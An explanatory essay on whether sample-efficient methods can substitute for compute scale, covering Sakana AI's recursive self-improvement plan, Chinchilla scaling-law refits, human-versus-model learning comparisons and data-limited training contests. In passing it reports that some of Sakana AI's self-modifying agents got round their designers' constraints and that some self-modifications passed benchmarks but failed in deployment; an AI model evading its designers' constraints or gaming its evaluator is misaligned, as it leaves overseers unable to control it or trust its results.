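# Sample efficiency and compute scale as routes to capable AI, and whether self-improvement can run on modest compute

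## The claims in dispute and the terms they use

Compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train and run AI systems. Developers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each an addition or multiplication of two numbers, or in chips, converted to the equivalent number of a standard chip. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable current systems, have made progress mainly by using more compute. Some researchers think that better methods could replace much of it. The disagreement has become more pressing now that AI systems take part in AI research. If these systems can improve their own successors, it matters whether the work takes one of the world's largest data centres or a cluster that a university could afford.

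Sakana AI, which Llion Jones and David Ha (both formerly of Google) started in Tokyo with Ren Ito in 2023, has staked a research programme on the cheaper possibility. On 5 June 2026 the company announced a laboratory for recursive self-improvement (RSI), meaning AI that improves the systems or methods behind the next, better AI, which then repeats the step. The announcement, Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence*, lays out four phases:

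1. Agent-native models: base models and simulators designed from the start for agents that carry out open-ended tasks, rather than for chat.
2. The AI Scientist: those models do research by themselves from beginning to end.
3. Recursive self-improvement: agents write, benchmark and verify the code of their own underlying architectures.
4. Democratized AI: countries and institutions that could never match the largest clusters build the systems they need, and self-improvement becomes "a public good rather than a winner-take-all asset".

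Sakana AI does not say how much compute it means by the "modest" amount it believes will be enough. It does describe Japan's compute as large by world standards but small beside that of the hyperscalers, the cloud companies with the biggest data centres. It says its advances should compound on "national, rather than hyperscale, compute budgets". A national budget is still far more than most of the institutions considered in phase four could obtain.

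As evidence, Sakana AI cites earlier projects including ShinkaEvolve, a program-search system that solved problems with 150 "samples", and ALE-Agent, which the company says won a programming contest on $1,300 of compute. It also acknowledges that, in two years of such work, some self-modifications passed benchmarks but then failed in deployment, and some agents got round their designers' constraints. There is no proof yet that self-improving systems can offset the advantage of large data centres, as the technology news site The Decoder noted in *Sakana AI bets AI that improves itself can break the compute arms race*.

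Ha makes the bet anyway in the belief that constraints produce intelligence. At a symposium in October 2026, described in Sakana AI (2026), Ha recalled training two-legged robots in simulation. When the objective also favoured a smaller body, lower energy use and a smaller neural network, the search produced a small machine that walked like an insect. Without those constraints, it produced a brainless giant that toppled towards the goal. But Ha limited only the robot, not the number of robots the search could try, so the example doesn't show that an efficient design can be found with little compute. The comparison with evolution has the same problem, because a human brain runs on little power but an enormous number of organisms lived and died before it evolved.

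### The case for scale

The best-known argument on the other side is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Richard Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward). Drawing on 70 years of AI research, Sutton concluded that general methods that exploit computation win in the end, by a large margin, because computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. In Sutton's examples, researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a program, which helps at first, but progress levels off and a simpler method overtakes theirs by using far more computation. In chess, deep search on special hardware beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, to the dismay of people who had spent years encoding how humans understand the game. The same pattern appeared in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical models beat programs that drew on knowledge of phonemes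 and the vocal tract. A 2026 essay on the economics site Econlib adds the more recent examples of AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing itself, and GPT-3, but argues that limits on energy and data will make clever algorithms necessary too.

Sutton's essay argues against building in human knowledge, a narrower claim than its title has come to suggest. It does not argue against general methods that get more out of each unit of compute, and it names search and learning as the two that scale. Sakana AI's evolutionary programs are a form of search, so the two sides' methods are more similar than they seem. They disagree about whether to treat compute as limited. Sutton complains that researchers work as if the compute available to them were constant, when much more always becomes available within a few years. Sakana AI chooses to design for a limited supply.

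Falling prices help a developer on a fixed budget. Jürgen Schmidhuber, Sakana AI's chief scientific adviser, told the October symposium that computing gets ten times cheaper every five years, and that this is why techniques from 1991 now run on phones. But cheaper chips help every developer, and frontier developers are also spending more. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the hyperscalers have quadrupled their capital spending since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023.

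François Chollet, the researcher behind the ARC-AGI tests of reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles, claims that anyone who truly understood intelligence could build artificial general intelligence, a system able to take on the range of problems a person can, for only about a million dollars. The Decoder (2025) reported the claim with a reply from Toby Pohlen, a founding member of xAI who had worked at DeepMind. Pohlen said that DeepMind had once shared Chollet's view, but the evidence kept pointing the other way. Chollet doesn't deny that cheaper computing drove the advances of the 2010s, but argues in The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling, ARC-3 and his path to AGI* that the pursuit of ever larger models blurred the difference between memorised skill and general intelligence.

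Chollet's figure is the cost of building the system if the builder already has the theory. It excludes the cost of finding the theory, which could be a million dollars or many billions. Nobody has built such a system, so the figure remains a conjecture about how simple intelligence will turn out to be.

### Training, inference and experiments

A budget of "a million dollars" is also ambiguous unless we know which compute it covers. Training compute is used to set a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, by passing data through it. Inference compute is used to run the finished model. Each time someone asks a chatbot to summarise a letter, the developer pays for a little more of it. Experimental compute is used to find out what to train. Before a large run, for example, a developer may train 50 small models to choose between two designs, generate artificial data, or train a mid-sized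 model that it never releases.

Experiments take the largest share of research and development (R&D) compute at the companies with usable figures. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI's spending in 2024 with that of MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed theirs in stock-market filings. Final training runs, which produced the released models, took 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's $5 billion, 22.6 per cent of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3 per cent of Z.ai's $216 million. The error bars are wide, and MiniMax's share drops to about 12 per cent without its video models. These are also shares of spending. The final runs' share of the FLOP performed is probably somewhat higher, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

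A developer who divides spending as OpenAI does would spend about $9 million leading up to a $1 million final run. The Decoder's article describes Chollet's figure in one place as training costs alone and in another as a total that includes them, and these two readings could differ by a factor of ten.

GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks that developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more compute in total, since OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. A smaller final run therefore does not necessarily mean a retreat from scale. Inference also uses a large share of compute. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and inference, and Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for training models and $2.7 billion on inference that year.

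### Scaling and two kinds of efficiency

Scaling means improving performance by enlarging the model, its training data and its compute while keeping the method largely the same. A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token (a word or part of one) of training data. A developer who makes the model ten times larger and trains it on ten times as much text therefore needs a hundred times the compute. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts how much the model's error will fall with such increases.

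Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. If one program learns to recognise a bird species from 20 photographs and another needs 2,000, the first is a hundred times as sample-efficient. Compute efficiency is how little compute a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. If a programmer rewrites a training method so that a model learns equally well from the same text in five days instead of ten on the same chips, compute efficiency has doubled but sample efficiency hasn't changed.

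The two can also move in opposite directions. Suppose that two training methods produce language models of equal quality, with these invented figures:

| | Method A | Method B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | 1 billion | 10 billion |
| Different tokens in the data | 20 billion | 2 billion |
| Passes over the data | 1 | 10 |
| Tokens read in all | 20 billion | 20 billion |
| Training compute (6 × parameters × tokens read) | 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP |

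If method B needs a tenth of the data that method A needs but ten times the compute, a hospital with few patient records and plenty of chips should choose B. A developer with a small cluster and the whole web to learn from should choose A, and Sakana AI describes a developer much closer to this one. Greater sample efficiency helps when data is short, but whether it also helps when compute is short depends on the method.

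The word "sample" also has two meanings. In statistics and machine learning, a sample is an observation from which a model learns, such as a photograph, a sentence or one move in a game with its result. In evolutionary search, a program proposes candidate solutions, tests them, keeps the best and varies them again. Each candidate is called a sample because the program draws it from a pool of possibilities. Each field counts what it needs to use sparingly, which is data in machine learning and tests in evolutionary search. Sakana AI uses the word both ways. When it introduced a separate research group in September, Sakana AI (2026) observed that biological intelligence needs far less data to generalise robustly, which refers to training data. ShinkaEvolve's 150 samples are candidates that the system tested, so "evaluation count" is a less confusing name for that number.

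A search with a low evaluation count can still be expensive. Its compute cost is roughly the evaluation count multiplied by the cost of proposing and testing one candidate. If each candidate is a short program that costs ten cents to write and check, 150 of them cost $15. If each is a new way of training language models, and a fair test takes a million-dollar training run, 150 of them cost $150 million, which is more than MiniMax spent on all its R&D compute in a year.

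### Recursive self-improvement

At the symposium, Schmidhuber described recursive self-improvement as learning that also improves how it learns, and then how it makes those improvements. For example, suppose a model rewrites its developer's training code so that the next model needs 20 per cent less compute. If the next model is no better at this kind of work, the result is one useful saving. The process becomes recursive if the next model is better at it and finds savings that its predecessor missed.

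Recursion alone doesn't make progress speed up. If successive rounds of self-improvement cut the compute needed for training by 20 per cent, then 10, then 5, halving each time, the process can go on forever, but training will always need at least about 65 per cent of the original compute. Self-sustaining acceleration is a stronger condition, under which progress keeps getting faster with no growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips. The exponential self-improvement that Sakana AI describes would require something close to it.

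The compute a self-improvement loop needs depends on what it changes. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, which is the code, prompts and tools around the model. Sakana AI's Darwin Gödel Machine, for instance, changes the scaffold by rewriting the agent's code. Testing a new scaffold requires running the agent on some tasks, which takes inference compute. Phase three of the roadmap changes the model's architecture, and testing a new architecture requires training a model. Both kinds of loop also need an evaluator, the test or score that decides which changes to keep. A weak evaluator can let bad changes through. Sakana AI reports, among other failures, changes that passed benchmarks and then failed in use.

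### Three separate claims

The belief that self-improvement can run on "modest, sample-efficient compute" and so become a public good contains three claims. The substitution claim is that learning from fewer samples can replace scale. The low-compute loop claim is that AI can keep improving AI with little compute. The access claim is that many countries and institutions could then have their own loop.

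None of these claims guarantees the next. A self-improvement loop might run on modest compute only because someone else had already trained its model on a huge cluster. That would support the claim that the loop needs little compute, but not the substitution claim. A company might find a very efficient method and keep it secret, in which case the access claim would fail. Access could also come without efficiency, if a frontier developer released the parameters of a self-improving system for anyone to download.

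Evidence on the substitution claim comes from scaling laws, comparisons with human learners, and experiments that limit data and also measure compute. To support the claim, these experiments have to show that a method using less data can reach the same performance without more compute. It also helps to know whether the advantage holds at larger scale, because an advantage that grows with compute is most useful to whoever has the most compute.

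A claim that self-improvement can run on modest compute must account for the inference that proposes changes, the tests that judge them and the training of the model the loop started from. Sakana AI's products show why that training matters. Its Fugu system is a language model that directs a pool of other models and, according to Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu*, "dynamically orchestrates the world's best models", so much of its ability comes from frontier training. The company has since decided to train its own language models from scratch and hopes to release a small one in spring 2027, which will give a better idea of what its approach can do without relying on models that others trained at large scale. Evidence of self-improvement should also include gains that continue over many rounds and carry over to tasks outside the evaluator. Economic models can identify the conditions under which such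 gains would lead to further gains, but only experiments can show whether those conditions hold.

The records relevant to the access claim are those showing who holds compute, how far other developers trail the frontier and how quickly methods spread. The leaders don't hold all the compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 per cent of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Followers may also need fewer experiments, because they can read what the leaders publish, train on the outputs of the leaders' models (a practice called distillation) or learn that something is possible. Denain and Wu reasoned that, if so, followers would devote a larger share of their R&D compute to final training runs. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and Denain and Wu left the question open because they had data on only three companies.

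## Scaling laws and the comparison with human learning

A large language model can reach a given level of performance with less text than a small one, so developers could raise sample efficiency just by building bigger models. Researchers have measured how size and data trade off, so we can calculate how much data this would save and test whether size could explain why people learn from so little language.

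### The Chinchilla formula

The best-known measurements come from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, which measures how badly the trained model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are estimated constants. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can be certain how a sentence will continue. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from limited training data. Adding parameters reduces the first of these terms but doesn't change the second.

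The team also worked out how best to divide a fixed amount of training compute between model size and data. The two should grow in equal proportion, which in practice means about 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used the same compute as the company's earlier model Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and about a fifth of the data, and it outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

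The published constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, read 240 of the results off a chart and refitted the formula. They found that DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, and the original team confirmed this.

| Constant | Original | Refit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
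| a | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| b | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

The original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts DeepMind's other estimates. The refit gives about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tests how much various changes to the analysis would affect the original guidance, and also supports it.

### How much data extra size can save

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, uses the formula in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026) to argue that size can't explain the human advantage. Patel starts with a compute-optimal model, meaning one whose developer has split the compute in the best way between size and data. He then lets the number of parameters grow without limit, holds the loss fixed, and asks how much less data the model would need. His answer is a factor of about ten. The calculation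 goes like this:

1. Making a model 1 per cent larger lowers the size penalty by about *a* per cent. To keep compute constant, the developer must use 1 per cent less data, which raises the data penalty by about *b* per cent. At the best split these two changes cancel out, so *a* × size penalty = *b* × data penalty.
2. The two penalties together therefore equal (a + b)/a times the data penalty.
3. With unlimited parameters, the size penalty disappears. The loss then stays the same if the data penalty grows to (a + b)/a times its old value.
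4. Since the data penalty is B/Dᵇ, that happens when D falls by a factor of (a + b)/a raised to the power 1/b.

The factor is 8.5 with the original constants and 7.1 with the refitted ones, so Patel's figure is a little high. The factor doesn't depend on the model's starting size.

Nobody can build an infinite model, but the formula also gives the cost of moving in that direction. These figures use the refitted constants and hold the loss at Chinchilla's level:

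| Parameters | Tokens needed | Training compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | 1× |
| 700 billion | 390 billion | 2.8× |
| 7 trillion | 255 billion | 18× |
| 70 trillion | 215 billion | 150× |
| Unlimited | 190 billion | Unlimited |

Most of the saving in data comes from the first tenfold increase in model size. Further increases take much more compute and save very little additional data, so they improve sample efficiency slightly while reducing compute efficiency.

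The lower rows are also far outside the range the researchers tested. A model with 7 trillion parameters and 255 billion tokens has 0.04 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter from their main fit, because those runs had much higher losses than the formula could account for. If losses really are higher at such low ratios, the true saving is smaller than the table shows.

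Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, also found that the formula is least accurate when model size and data are badly out of balance. They get more accurate predictions by raising the sum of the two penalties to a power before adding E, so that the value of extra parameters depends on how much data there is. The calculation above still works with their version, because a fixed loss still means a fixed sum, but the fitted exponents change. The maximum saving falls from about 8 times to 2.7 times on the team's own training runs, and from about 14 times to 7.7 times on a larger set of runs by another group. The change matters much less for DeepMind's original runs, where the two versions predict about equally well.

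Increasing a model's size saves more data when the original model is small for the amount of text it was trained on. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter minimises training compute alone. Many developers train a small model on far more text because it will take less compute to run. Most of such a model's avoidable loss comes from its small size. For a model with 10 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, the refitted formula implies that unlimited size could cut the data needed for the same loss by a factor of about 100. Patel's factor of ten is therefore not a general limit, though even a hundredfold saving covers only a small part of the gap with people.

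### The data a person learns from

Patel estimates that a person hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million words by adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which is at least 50,000 times as much and possibly a million times. Extending the refitted formula down to 200 million tokens gives a loss of about 3.7 even for an infinitely large model, compared with 2.0 for Chinchilla. The model's uncertainty about the next token would be equivalent to a choice among 42 equally likely options, compared with seven for Chinchilla.

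Patel concludes that humans are on a different scaling curve. The arithmetic supports this for next-token prediction, but people are worse than language models at that task and better at many others. We don't know what loss a model would need to match an adult's general abilities, or whether a small fall in loss might greatly improve some skill. We can use the formula to rule out size as the whole explanation, but not to work out how much of the rest comes from a better learning algorithm.

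One objection to Patel's comparison is that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining, so a newborn doesn't start from nothing. Patel replies that the genome is far too small to hold a trained network. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, of which 1 to 2 per cent codes for proteins, while frontier models take up terabytes. The genome actually holds about 0.75 gigabytes, since each of its 3 billion base pairs carries two bits. Patel thinks evolution supplied something more like the settings of the learning process and the goals it pursues.

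That reply rules out the idea that people inherit their knowledge as finished parameters. Evolution could still have contributed a good learning rule, which can be short yet take an enormous search to find.

Patel also argues that evolution can't explain why a model needs so much data for each further skill after pretraining. An educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred teachers, whereas developers pay hundreds of experts to produce examples and marking schemes for a single skill. A model may also attempt each practice task hundreds or thousands of times, where a student would try it once or twice.

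Models do learn some things quickly, though. A frontier model can often use unfamiliar software correctly after reading its manual once, as long as the manual stays in the text it is working from. This learning doesn't change the model's parameters, so it doesn't carry over to the next conversation. AI compares least favourably with people on skills that have to be retained.

Another objection is that words are a small part of what a child takes in. Patel accepts that sensory data might raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. The total is much larger if counted in bits, because the retinas send about 12 million bits a second to the brain. Over the first 12 years of life, that comes to perhaps 15 times the information in 40 trillion tokens of text. But Patel points out that people born blind or deaf have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Deaf people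 who depend on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. General intelligence evidently doesn't require vision, though vision may help a child learn what "zebra" means.

### What people already know

A stronger criticism is that these comparisons set an experienced person against an untrained network. A teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours already knows how objects move and what pedestrians tend to do. The network has to learn all this while learning to drive.

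*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much such knowledge helps people play. The researchers built a game where players must collect a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy, but didn't tell players the goal. They then changed the pictures to hide what people would normally recognise, kept the underlying game the same, and gave each version to 120 new players. In another version, they changed how the ladders worked.

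| Version of the game | Average time to finish (minutes) |
| --- | --- |
| Original | 1.8 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 |
| Background that disguises platforms and ladders | 4.7 |
| Enemy and spikes drawn as ice creams and coins, with other misleading pictures | 6.1 |
| Platforms and ladders that all look different | 7.6 |
| Decoy blocks that hide where the objects are | 7.7 |
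| All the visual cues about objects hidden together | 20 |

In the hardest version, players died 40 times on average and explored almost at random. So many dropped out that the researchers raised the pay. Many players said they could solve the game only by memorising it.

Prior knowledge clearly matters a great deal, but the experiment also gives a rough idea of how much of the human advantage it leaves unexplained. In a simpler game, people needed about 3,000 actions to win, or 6,500 when the pictures gave no clues, while a reinforcement-learning program needed about 4 million either way. Hiding the clues cut the human advantage from about 1,300 times to 600. In the main game, hiding all the cues about objects made people 11 times slower. The full effect of prior knowledge is probably greater, because the slowest players dropped out and those who remained still understood gravity and how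 to use the arrow keys. Still, most of the difference between people and that 2018 program remained after the researchers removed what knowledge they could.

### What it costs to close the gap

People can also learn from things that haven't happened. A driver can imagine braking too late and learn from that without having the accident. Some AI agents do something similar with a world model, a network that predicts the results of possible actions. EfficientZero V2 and Dreamer 4, for example, use one to learn games from much less real play. This takes more computation, because the agent has to generate and learn from many imagined moves for each real one.

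The brain's size may help as well. It has 100 to 150 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, while Patel puts frontier models at about 5 trillion parameters. If one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, which is very uncertain, the 70-trillion-parameter row in the table above is the closest to a human brain. To match Chinchilla's loss, a model of that size would still need about a thousand times as many words as a person hears, and 150 times Chinchilla's training compute.

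Size is a better explanation in the case of driving, because the network that steers a car has to fit into the car's computer. The widely used version of Tesla's computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for perhaps 32 billion parameters at four bits each. The brain has several thousand times as many synapses, so Tesla has good reason to make up for a small network with a lot of data. For years, developers of language models had a similar incentive to use more data, because another page of web text cost less than the computing needed to learn more from the pages they already had.

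People who explain the gap in these ways conclude that most methods of closing it will use more compute, such as enlarging the model, letting it practise in imagination, or having it write new text based on old documents. On this view, human sample efficiency is no reason to expect human-level AI from a home computer, and training such a system would take at least a thousand times the compute of the best gaming chip.

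The conclusion fits existing methods, except for some that save both data and compute. It is weaker as a forecast, because undiscovered methods may not involve the same trade-off.

### Could one gaming chip be enough?

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for clues to how future AI might work, expects a future method to break this pattern. *Foom & Doom 1: "Brain in a box in a basement"* (2025) argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has yet discovered, and offers the human brain as proof that it exists. Once someone finds it, far more powerful and compute-efficient AI could appear very suddenly. Byrnes guesses that one consumer gaming GPU would be enough to train a human-level system from scratch and run it at human speed.

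This would be a dramatic change. The RTX 4090, the gaming chip Byrnes uses as an example, can perform 83 trillion floating-point operations a second. At full speed, it would take about 220 years to repeat the training of Chinchilla, a four-year-old model that is far below human level.

Byrnes bases the guess mainly on how much computing the brain does, and much less on how little data it needs. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he argues that 10¹⁴ FLOP a second is a very conservative upper limit on the computing that artificial general intelligence (AGI) needs. He also thinks the brain stores at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, despite having 100 trillion synapses. That is about 12 gigabytes, which fits in the chip's memory.

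At 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, a brain would use about 6 × 10²² FLOP in 20 years, a tenth of what DeepMind used to train Chinchilla. If Byrnes is right about the brain, people are efficient in both data and compute, and a machine could in principle be as well.

In the discussion of that post, readers challenged the estimate. One argued that a GPU reaches its top speed only on dense grids of numbers, whereas the brain's connections are sparse. A GPU imitating them would therefore spend most of its operations multiplying by zero, and would need about 10¹⁷ FLOP a second. On that figure, 20 years of life comes to a hundred times Chinchilla's training compute, and the brain is no longer an example of learning with little compute. The same reader calculated that it would take about 100 GPUs just to fetch the data for 100 trillion synapses fast enough. A computer engineer put the memory at 68 terabytes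 and the hardware at perhaps $50 million.

Byrnes answers that these figures assume a program must copy the brain connection by connection. Ten neighbouring synapses may act as a single connection, and a cluster of 100 nerve cells may perform a calculation that a chip could do in a few steps. He thinks a count of synapses overstates the brain's capacity by a factor of 100 to 1,000, but says he is hazy on the details. The two sides differ by about a thousandfold on the compute required, and they can't settle the disagreement by measuring the brain more carefully unless they also learn which parts of its activity matter.

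Byrnes doesn't accept that prior experience explains the gap either. He agrees that it is unfair to compare 30 hours of driving lessons with all the data a self-driving car company collects. But he points out that no existing algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one could, he says, Waymo and Tesla would have used it, because that would have been much easier.

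This is a fairer test, and current methods would probably fail it. It is less clear that we can infer the reason from the companies' choices, because the resulting network might be too large for a car and training it might need more compute than the companies would spend. If an algorithm passed Byrnes's test on a huge cluster, that would prove the missing ingredient exists, but it would not make it available to a university.

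Byrnes also thinks imagined practice explains little of the human advantage. People who replay yesterday's events in their heads stop paying attention to today's, so in his view the replay replaces some of their experience and adds little to the total. But he is describing conscious rehearsal, and the brain may also rehearse in ways we don't notice.

### Whether developers need human efficiency

Yarrow Bouchard also thinks that current AI lacks something fundamental, but draws the opposite conclusion about timing. In *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, Bouchard (2025) puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well below one in a thousand. Bouchard defines general intelligence as the ability to learn quickly, so a large collection of slowly acquired skills doesn't qualify. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists data efficiency as one of six basic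 problems that researchers must solve before reaching AGI.

Bouchard's main example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. After learning from 971,000 human games, it played itself for 60,000 years of game time. Even a professional who played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have 23 years of practice, so Bouchard calculates that people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster. AlphaStar's published training set-up implies closer to 13,000 years of self-play, which would reduce the ratio to about 600.

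Bouchard thinks scaling can't make up the difference. Some skills, such as psychotherapy or closed-door negotiation, leave few records to learn from, and others change faster than a slow learner can follow. Bouchard also cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that another increase in reinforcement learning as large as the one developers have already made would take five times the world's annual electricity generation. This is a serious objection to scaling current methods, but it doesn't rule out the better method that Byrnes expects, and we can't infer from the size of the gap when someone will find one.

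In 2026, AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. So another part of the case no longer holds, namely Bouchard's November 2025 claim that no language model had produced a single correct and novel idea in any scientific or technical field. The systems needed far more training data than any mathematician, so original work does not require human sample efficiency, at least in a subject where a computer can check the answers.

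Patel stresses the gap as much as Bouchard does, but thinks frontier developers can make a great deal of money without closing it. A person who had to read all the public code on the internet to become a competent programmer would not live long enough, but a company can train a model on all of it, run as many copies as it likes, and spread the cost over billions of conversations.

Spreading the cost this way favours large developers. Suppose training a model costs $1 billion. That adds ten cents to each use if customers use the model 10 billion times, but $1,000 if a small country's ministries use their own model a million times. An organisation that uses its model so little has more to gain from sample efficiency than a frontier developer, provided it can afford the compute.

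Patel says frontier developers plan to automate AI research first and leave the automated researchers to solve sample efficiency. Bouchard thinks this is impossible because research changes constantly and a system that learns slowly can't keep up. The mathematical results of 2026 make his claim hard to defend as a general rule. But a computer can check a proof with little compute, whereas a new training method needs test runs. If an automated researcher needs a thousand test runs to learn what a person would learn from ten, it will use a hundred times as much compute on experiments.

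## Experiments in learning from limited data

We can see how often saving data requires extra compute by looking at experiments in which researchers compared different methods on the same amount of data.

### Learning English from 10 million words

The BabyLM Challenge is a yearly contest to train language models on about as many words as a child hears. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) gives the rules for the latest round. Entrants can use 100 million words in the main track or 10 million in the small one, and a model can usually train on its text up to ten times. The organisers limit the number of passes because entries with more compute did better in 2024, which gave well-funded groups an advantage. They don't limit compute itself, so an entrant can still use a bigger model.

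In the small track, the official baseline is GPT-2, a 2019 design with 124 million parameters. Training it on this much text takes about 10¹⁷ FLOP, which one modern data-centre chip can do in a few minutes. The baseline averages 37.4 points across the contest's tests. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes two entries that averaged 37.9 and 38.2, less than a point above the baseline, and ranked 60th and 53rd out of 127. The gains in grammar are larger. On a test where guessing scores 50 per cent, one of these entries picked the grammatical sentence from a pair 72 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for GPT-2.

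In 2025 the contest also had a track for models that learned from images and text, and none beat the baselines. This is weak evidence against the idea that children need so few words because they can also see. Few groups entered, and captioned pictures are a poor substitute for a child's experience.

According to Wilcox and colleagues (2025), the first BabyLM contest showed that a model can learn robust grammar from a human-sized amount of text, though not in the way a child does. But people want much more than grammar from a language model. Choshen and colleagues note that BabyLM-sized models still have trouble learning a task from examples in the prompt, which larger models do well. A method that improves a BabyLM model's grammar may not improve that ability.

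### Reading the same text again

The simplest way to save data is to use it more than once. In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on a text four times works almost as well as training once on four times as much text. Both require the same compute, so repetition cuts the data needed by three-quarters but doesn't help a developer who is short of compute. With many more passes, a model starts to memorise its training text and gets worse at predicting other text, a problem called overfitting.

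Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured this damage by training hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters for up to 16 passes. The simplest version of their formula adds one term to the Chinchilla formula:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/(U(1 + R))ᵇ + P × R × N/U

U is the number of different tokens in the text, R is the number of extra passes after the first, and P is a fitted constant. In the first three terms, repeated text counts the same as new text. The last term is a penalty for overfitting that grows with the number of repeats and with the size of the model relative to its data.

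The team used a fuller version of the formula to choose a model size and number of passes for 500 million tokens of data and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. It gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, whereas the Chinchilla formula gave 700 million parameters and ten passes. They trained both models with the same data and compute. The larger model did better, with a perplexity (the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave a model equally uncertain) of 17.7, compared with 20.4 for the smaller one.

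Developers can also reduce overfitting with weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) found that large models trained on little data need about 30 times the usual weight decay. The team used only 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on compute. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, a technique called ensembling. Their best ensemble had five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, and ordinary training would have needed 3.75 times as much text to match it. If each model made 16 passes over the text, as the team's rule for choosing settings implies, training all five took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The team also reports a 5.17-fold saving in data, but this is a projection for infinitely many models of infinite size.

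Ensembles also take a lot of compute to run, because every model has to process every request. Distillation avoids much of this computation. The team had eight small models write text, then trained a single small model on that text and the original data. The single model kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's advantage.

Kim and colleagues report an even larger saving in mathematics. They started from a model that Meta had already trained, and an ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text beat a single model trained on 73 billion. The 17.5-fold saving applies only to the last stage of training. The comparison also isn't entirely fair, because the team tuned the settings for the small dataset but used another group's published settings for the large one. Changing the batch size alone raised the average score on the small dataset from 30.6 to 34.5.

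### The Slowrun contest

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) is an open contest to get the lowest loss from 100 million tokens of web text. It has separate tracks for different amounts of compute. Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, list the losses that ordinary training reaches with 100 million to 2 billion tokens, so we can convert each record into a data saving. These are the records as of early May 2026, with compute in hours on one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip:

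| Track | H100-hours | Loss | Text needed by ordinary training | Data saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 2 | 3.332 | 440 million tokens | 4.4× |
| 1 hour | 8 | 3.195 | 610 million tokens | 6.1× |
| 2 hours | 16 | 3.144 | 750 million tokens | 7.5× |
| Unlimited | 2,200 | 3.001 | 1.21 billion tokens | 12.1× |

Increasing compute eightfold raises the saving from 4.4 to 7.5 times, but a further increase of about 140 times raises it only to 12.1 times.

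Better methods helped too. The first entry, in February, took 47 minutes and reached a loss of 3.402. Five days later, an entry in the 15-minute track reached a lower loss with less than a third of the compute. By late April, the data saving in the one-hour track had risen from 3.9-fold to 6.1-fold, with runs that took only about a quarter longer than the first.

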